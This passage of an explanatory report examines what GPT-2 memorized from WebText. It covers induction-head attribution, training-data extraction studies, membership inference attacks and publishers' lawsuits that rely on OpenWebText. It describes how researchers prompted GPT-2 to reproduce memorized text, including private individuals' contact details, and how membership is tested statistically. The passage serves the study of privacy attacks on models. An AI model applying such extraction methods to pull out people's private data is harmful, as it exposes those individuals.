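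The strongest evidence comes from studies that find influential documents and then check them by retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced the origin of induction heads in four small Pythia models. An induction head is a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. They adapted the influence formula by replacing the query's loss with a measure of how well one head continues such patterns, and using only that head's parameters.

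They scored every training sample from the period in which the heads form. Then they retrained the models with the original data order and settings, either leaving out the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, or including them twice. Leaving these samples out delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out the same number of random samples made almost no difference. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, database records, mathematical papers in LaTeX and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters.

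GPT-2's training data probably contained much less of this material, because OpenAI extracted article text from web pages, whereas The Pile includes large amounts of code and LaTeX. Repetitive text may well have sped up the formation of induction heads in GPT-2 too, but it would have been a different kind of text, perhaps lists, song lyrics or sports results. Nobody can check this without both WebText and a way to repeat OpenAI's training run.

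Even for Pythia, Chen and colleagues did not find a small set of documents that induction heads depended on. Models trained without the top samples eventually developed induction heads about as strong as those in the other models. The heads still began to form when the team ignored a random 95% of the samples. High-scoring documents affected how soon the heads appeared, but the ability seems to come from patterns throughout the training data. If the same is true of GPT-2, researchers with WebText could identify documents that helped its induction heads form, but not a small set that the heads required.

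## What did GPT-2 memorize, and can a text be shown to have been in its training data?

GPT-2 can reproduce hundreds of passages that OpenAI has confirmed were in WebText, and it has almost certainly memorized many more. For passages OpenAI hasn't checked, outsiders can sometimes show that GPT-2 must have learned the words from its training data, but they can rarely show which page the words came from or how many copies GPT-2 trained on.

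### How many documents contained a memorized string

Every language model memorizes some text. GPT-2 can recite common software licences, for example, which appear on thousands of web pages. Carlini and colleagues were more concerned about text that a model had memorized from only a few pages, because it is more likely to be private. They therefore defined k-eidetic memorization. A model has k-eidetically memorized a string s if someone can get the model to produce s by giving it other text to continue, and if

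|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

Here X is the training data and x is a single document, so at most k training documents contain the string. A lower k means stronger memorization.

Anyone can check whether GPT-2 produces a string, because its weights are public, but finding k, the number of training documents that contain the string, requires WebText. A web search is a poor substitute because it can find pages that were not in WebText. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce a long random identifier that Google found on three pages, only one of which was in WebText. A replica's count can be too low or too high, since the replica may lack the page that GPT-2 trained on or contain copies that WebText did not.

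In this definition, k counts the documents that contain a string, not the string's occurrences, so a k of 1 doesn't mean that GPT-2 memorized the string after one exposure. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 memorized, each from a single document that repeated it between 10 and 311 times. If GPT-2 made about 12 passes over WebText, it processed even the least repeated of these strings about 120 times.

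### The passages OpenAI checked

Carlini and colleagues looked for memorized text by generating 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2 XL. They generated a third of the samples without a prompt, a third without a prompt but with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from a prompt of a few words of web text.

The team then ranked the samples in six ways to find those most likely to be memorized. Many of the samples to which GPT-2 XL gives the highest probability merely repeat a phrase, so most of the rankings compared GPT-2 XL's result with another measure of how predictable the text was. These measures came from GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, a file compression program, and GPT-2 XL itself, run on the same text in lower case. If GPT-2 XL gives a passage a high probability but the passage compresses poorly, it is unlikely to be simple repetition.

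The team ranked each of three sets of samples in six ways, which gave 18 lists. They took 100 samples from near the top of each list, searched for them on Google, and sent all 1,800 to OpenAI.

OpenAI searched WebText for the samples using a fuzzy match. A sample passed if all its three-word sequences occurred close together. This allows for small differences in how the text is divided into tokens, but it can also pass a sample whose three-word sequences appear in a different order. For some strings, OpenAI separately searched the whole corpus and supplied exact counts.

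This process confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. On the best list, 67 of the 100 samples were memorized. Ranking by GPT-2 XL's probability alone found only 9 and 3 memorized passages per 100 in the two sets generated without a prompt.

The largest group was news, with 109 passages, followed by log files and error reports with 79. Sixteen passages contained contact details for private individuals. Some of the text had since disappeared from its original web page. If a page changed before Gokaslan and Cohen downloaded it, OpenWebText may lack text that GPT-2 can still reproduce.

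The number of memorized passages must be far higher than 604, because the team checked only 1,800 of its 600,000 samples. What GPT-2 reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. A slightly more descriptive prompt increased the number of digits of pi it gave correctly from 25 to 799.

Carlini and colleagues extended one memorized passage until GPT-2 XL had reproduced an entire source code file of 1,450 lines. A file that long must far exceed the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, which suggests that OpenAI split long pages and trained GPT-2 on all the parts, rather than cutting the pages off.

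### What GPT-2 small memorized

Carlini and colleagues also tested how often a string has to occur before GPT-2 memorizes it. They found a training document that listed links to Reddit discussions and repeated some of the links many times. OpenAI confirmed that the researchers' counts were within 5% of the true counts in WebText.

For each model size, the team gave the model the text that came before the links, generated 10,000 continuations and checked which links appeared. If a link didn't appear, they made the task easier by also supplying the random six-character code near the end of the link. They then used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once instead of choosing one token at a time.

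| Occurrences of the link | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 359 | Yes | Yes | With help |
| 113 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 76 | Yes | With help | No |
| 72 | Yes | No | No |
| 64 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 56 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 51 (two links) | Yes | With help | No |
| 35 | Yes | With help | No |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 17 (two links) | No | No | No |
| 8 | No | No | No |

GPT-2 XL reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while GPT-2 small reproduced only the link that occurred 359 times, and needed help to do it. If GPT-2 small also made 12 passes over WebText, it processed the next most frequent link about 1,400 times without learning to complete it.

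These numbers come from 13 links in one document, so 33 is not a general threshold. GPT-2 XL memorized one 87-character random string that occurred only 10 times, yet it failed to reproduce two links that occurred 17 times. The large difference between the models is more informative than the exact counts.

Evidence of memorization in GPT-2 XL can't be assumed to hold for GPT-2 small, the model most interpretability researchers study. The 604 confirmed passages all came from GPT-2 XL, and some of the rankings placed passages higher if GPT-2 small predicted them badly. A researcher looking for where GPT-2 small stores a memorized passage should first check that the model can reproduce it.

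A string that GPT-2 small can't recite may still have appeared in its training data hundreds of times. The model may also have learned something about the string. A researcher can test for this by comparing the model's loss on the string with its loss on invented strings in the same format.

### Searching public text instead of WebText

OpenAI's help made the 604 confirmations reliable, but few researchers can get it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues developed an automatic check that doesn't need the original corpus. They combined four public text collections (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a 9-terabyte dataset, more than 200 times the size of WebText. They then prompted GPT-2 XL with short snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the dataset for word-for-word matches.

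A match had to be at least 50 tokens long, and the team excluded text with little variety, such as lists of numbers. To choose the minimum length, they compared recent news articles with older text. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that to be safe.

About 1.35 million tokens of GPT-2 XL's output, or 0.135%, belonged to a match. The matches contained 165,628 distinct 50-token strings. These are probably not all separate passages, because a 300-token passage contains 251 overlapping strings of that length. About 660 such passages would produce the total.

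The method misses any memorized text that was in WebText but isn't in the 9 terabytes. It can also overcount by including text that is in the 9 terabytes but wasn't in WebText. Nasr and colleagues expect very little overcounting, because a model is very unlikely to produce 50 varied tokens of existing text by chance. GPT-2 could have learned the words from a slightly different version of the page, but that version would still have been in its training data.

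The number of distinct strings also depends on how much text the model generates. Nasr and colleagues estimated how many more they would find with the Good–Turing method, which uses the strings that have appeared only once so far:

chance that the next memorized string is new ≈ (strings found exactly once) / (all memorized strings found, including repeats)

If 200 of the first 1,000 finds are strings that appeared only once, the next find has about a 20% chance of being new. Repeating this calculation gave an estimate of 692,314 distinct strings for GPT-2 XL, but the method tends to underestimate. For GPT-Neo 6B, a model trained on The Pile, the estimate was 3.6 million, and the team found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text.

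Both figures for GPT-2 XL are therefore best read as lower bounds, and they are a poor basis for comparing GPT-2 with models whose training data is public. GPT-Neo 1.3B had a slightly higher rate, 0.160%, but the team searched that model's actual training corpus. The difference could be due to memorized WebText pages missing from the 9 terabytes.

Even a perfect search of GPT-2's output would find only the memorized text it happens to produce. A more thorough test is to give the model the beginning of a training document and check whether it continues correctly. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-Neo 6B, only about 35% of the sequences the model could complete from their real beginnings also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of its ordinary output. Outsiders can't run this test on WebText, but they could run it on OpenWebText and find some of the documents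 the two corpora share.

### Studies of copying in GPT-2's output

Two other studies looked for copied passages in GPT-2's output, but they searched different corpora. With OpenAI's permission, McCoy and colleagues searched WebText, the real training data, in a set of analyses they called RAVEN. *Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2022) searched OpenWebText.

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of 1,000 words, but concluded that it also combined familiar parts into new text. Because they had WebText, they could confirm that GPT-2 hadn't copied a phrase word for word by checking that the phrase didn't occur there. A search of OpenWebText can't confirm this, because a phrase missing from it may have come from a page that only WebText contains.

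Lee and colleagues used samples that OpenAI had released from all four GPT-2 models. They took 10,000 samples for each model with each of three ways of choosing tokens. For each sample, they retrieved the ten most similar OpenWebText documents and looked for paraphrases and shared strings of at least 256 characters.

In samples from what appears to be GPT-2 small, they found word-for-word copying in 47 of 10,000 when the model used its full probability distribution, and in 65 and 70 when it chose only among the more likely tokens. GPT-2 small can therefore recite some fairly long passages, even though it failed with the links. These samples would be a good starting point for interpretability research on memorization in the small model.

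The copied passages had a median length of 483 characters, and the longest was 5,920. One newsletter sign-up notice appeared 9,978 times in OpenWebText. GPT-2 could only have learned the notice from WebText, so OpenAI's extraction programs must also have failed to remove it from at least some pages.

Lee and colleagues found that the median copied passage occurred six times in OpenWebText, and that GPT-2 had memorized many passages "without seeing them more than two times". Counts from OpenWebText can't establish the second claim, because a passage that occurs twice there may have occurred fifty times in WebText, particularly if OpenAI kept near-duplicates that Gokaslan and Cohen removed. The evidence for copying is much stronger, since GPT-2 could hardly have produced hundreds of characters of an existing text by chance.

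| Study | Text searched | What counted as a match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | WebText, searched by OpenAI | All three-word sequences close together | Checked only 1,800 samples |
| McCoy and colleagues | WebText | Identical sequences of words | Outsiders can't repeat it |
| Lee and colleagues | OpenWebText | At least 256 identical characters, for word-for-word copying | Misses text found only in WebText, and can't show how often GPT-2 saw a passage |
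| Nasr and colleagues | 9 terabytes of public text | At least 50 identical tokens | Misses text found only in WebText |

### What OpenWebText can show about membership

Finding a page in OpenWebText does not prove that it was in WebText. Given the known overlap, a randomly chosen OpenWebText document has at least a 29% chance of having been in WebText, though the true chance may be much higher. A page missing from OpenWebText could still have been in WebText, since up to 71% of WebText's documents may be missing from it.

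Other evidence can rule out a few texts. Text first written after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 can't have been in its training data. The documents in the WebText test sample weren't in it either, although some of their paragraphs may have been.

Showing that some words were in the training data is also easier than showing which page they came from. GPT-2 reproduced the random identifier, so anyone could conclude that the identifier had been in WebText. But three pages on the web contained it, and only OpenAI could show which of them GPT-2 had trained on.

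### Statistical tests for membership

A membership inference attack is a way to estimate, from the model alone, whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. This works badly for GPT-2, because its loss was only about 10% lower on training documents than on new ones. Loss usually varies more than that from one document to another, since a recipe or a legal notice is easier to predict than a poem.

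A stronger version measures how hard each text is for similar models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one called the Likelihood Ratio Attack. They trained many reference models with GPT-2's design on random halves of a set of documents, so that each document was in the training data of about half the models. For any document, they could then calculate

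score = p(observed loss | model trained on the document) / p(observed loss | model not trained on it)

A score well above 1 suggests that the document was in the tested model's training data. The team trained over 4,000 models and usually used 128 reference models for each test.

They measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. AUC never reached 0.7 for models trained with a single pass over the usual amount of data for their size. It was 0.683 for a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 7 million documents.

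GPT-2 made about 12 passes over its data, which should make the attack easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over about 7 million documents, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. GPT-2 small is similar in scale, with 124 million parameters and 8 million training documents, although its documents were longer. An AUC of about 0.8 would be useful for comparing large groups of documents, but a random training document would still score lower than a random new one about one time in five.

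A high score doesn't prove that a document was in the training data either. In one of the single-pass experiments, half of the documents were in the training data, but 287 of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores were not. The result for a particular document could also change with the random seed.

Outsiders can't repeat this attack properly on GPT-2. The reference models should have the same training data and settings as the target, apart from the documents left out. A researcher could train them on OpenWebText instead, but they would differ from GPT-2 in ways unrelated to membership. For example, if they assigned higher probability to curly quotation marks than GPT-2 does, that could change the score of every page containing those marks.

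One part of the problem is easier for GPT-2 than for many other models. A researcher can use the WebText test sample to measure how often a test wrongly identifies a new document as training data. If the test does this for a share a of the sample, and picks out a share F of a set of OpenWebText documents, then the share of that set that was in WebText is at least

(F − a) / (1 − a)

If a is 1% and F is 6%, for example, at least 5% of the OpenWebText documents would have been in GPT-2's training data. This calculation assumes that the test has the same error rate on new documents from both corpora. GPT-2's loss is higher on OpenWebText than on WebText, so the researcher would first have to match the documents for length and formatting. Even then, the result would apply to the group, not to any single document.

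Hayes and colleagues also checked whether documents that are easy to identify as training data are easy to extract, and found no such link. Of the 713 correctly identified documents, even the easiest to extract would have needed over 230,000 attempts for 90% confidence of success. A test can detect a document from its effect on GPT-2's loss even when GPT-2 can't reproduce it, so failure to reproduce a document is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data.

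### When a model completes text it never saw

If GPT-2 completes a text word for word, that does not necessarily prove the text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by removing text from a model's training data and retraining from scratch.

They trained models with GPT-2's architecture on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded whether it produced the next 25 exactly. A model the size of GPT-2 XL did this for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of these memorized 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model on the rest.

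The new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences. The team checked a random sample of these and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data, which the exact search had missed because of small differences. They then tried stricter filters. The strictest removed any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, and the model could then complete only about 1% of the deleted sequences. Many of the sequences it could still complete were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

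*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the deletion experiment with a different model, OLMo-2-1B. It found that many of the sequences the model could complete were software licences and other standard text. Such text exists in many slightly different copies, so if one exact version is deleted, a model can still learn it from the others.

These results weaken the evidence that GPT-2 trained on a specific document, but not the evidence that it learned the words from similar text. If GPT-2 completes 25 tokens of a news agency story, it may have trained on another newspaper's version. Completing a long random identifier is much stronger evidence, because the identifier can't be predicted from a pattern and near-duplicates of the page would normally contain the same one.

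Liu and colleagues also showed that a text can influence a model even when the training data contains no recognizable copy of it. They continued training several newer models on garbled versions of a short text, with random tokens in place of many of the real ones. With every second token replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original. Text like this is unlikely to appear in WebText, but the experiment shows that searching a corpus for shared phrases can't rule out every source.

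### How plaintiffs have used OpenWebText

News publishers suing OpenAI face the same problem as interpretability researchers, and some have used the same substitute. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June 2024. It alleged that WebText contained 16,793 distinct *Mother Jones* links, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Accused of Lifting Journalism to Train AI* (2024).

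That figure probably comes from OpenAI's list of the most common domains, which doesn't include individual addresses. A data scientist working for the center's lawyers used OpenWebText to identify particular articles. The complaint, as published on HackerNoon, reports 17,019 distinct links to *Mother Jones* and 415 to *Reveal*, the center's other publication, and attaches lists of the works. It attributes the small difference from WebText at least partly to when the two teams collected the pages.

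The complaint may refer to a different OpenWebText from Gokaslan and Cohen's. Paste reports that the complaint credits the corpus to scientists from Boston University and UC Berkeley, while Gokaslan and Cohen were at Brown. The data scientist may have used Joshua Peterson's project of the same name, whose list of links would make it easy to count web addresses.

The two totals for *Mother Jones* differ by only 1.3%, which suggests that both teams found a similar number of links to the site. The totals don't show that the links led to the same articles, or that the text of any particular article was in GPT-2's training data.

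Other publishers have relied on the domain list. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that two news sites suing OpenAI, Raw Story and AlterNet, were among its top 200 domains, with over 56,000 entries between them. According to a motion for reconsideration by Raw Story (2025), the court dismissed their case and refused to let them amend the complaint. The dispute was largely about whether they had shown a legal injury, not about what WebText contained. OpenAI has apparently used the list too, arguing in a brief reposted by HackerNoon that the *New York Times* was among the top 15 domains even though its articles were a tiny fraction of the data.

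No court seems to have decided whether OpenWebText is good evidence of what was in WebText. The closest ruling is *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), in which Judge Sidney Stein of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York considered which of several publishers' claims could go ahead. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the facts alleged in a complaint are true, so Stein repeated the publishers' description of WebText without finding that WebText contained any of their articles.

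The publishers accused OpenAI of removing authors' names, titles and copyright notices from their articles, and for this claim OpenAI's published recipe mattered more than any count of links. The Center for Investigative Reporting and a group of newspapers led by the New York *Daily News* had explained how Dragnet and Newspaper, the tools named in that recipe, leave out such information, and Stein allowed their claims against OpenAI to proceed. He dismissed the *Times*'s version because it gave no comparable detail.

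Stein also refused to dismiss claims about the GPT-2 and GPT-3 training data as too old. OpenAI argued that the publishers should have known about the copying by 2020, but he ruled that the company had not yet shown this.

The Center for Investigative Reporting filed another amended complaint against OpenAI in July 2026, according to MLex's *Center for Investigative Reporting files amended US complaint against OpenAI* (2026). In *Seattle Times v. OpenAI* (2026), filed that September, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI put their articles in datasets derived from WebText, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have reason to believe but can't yet prove.
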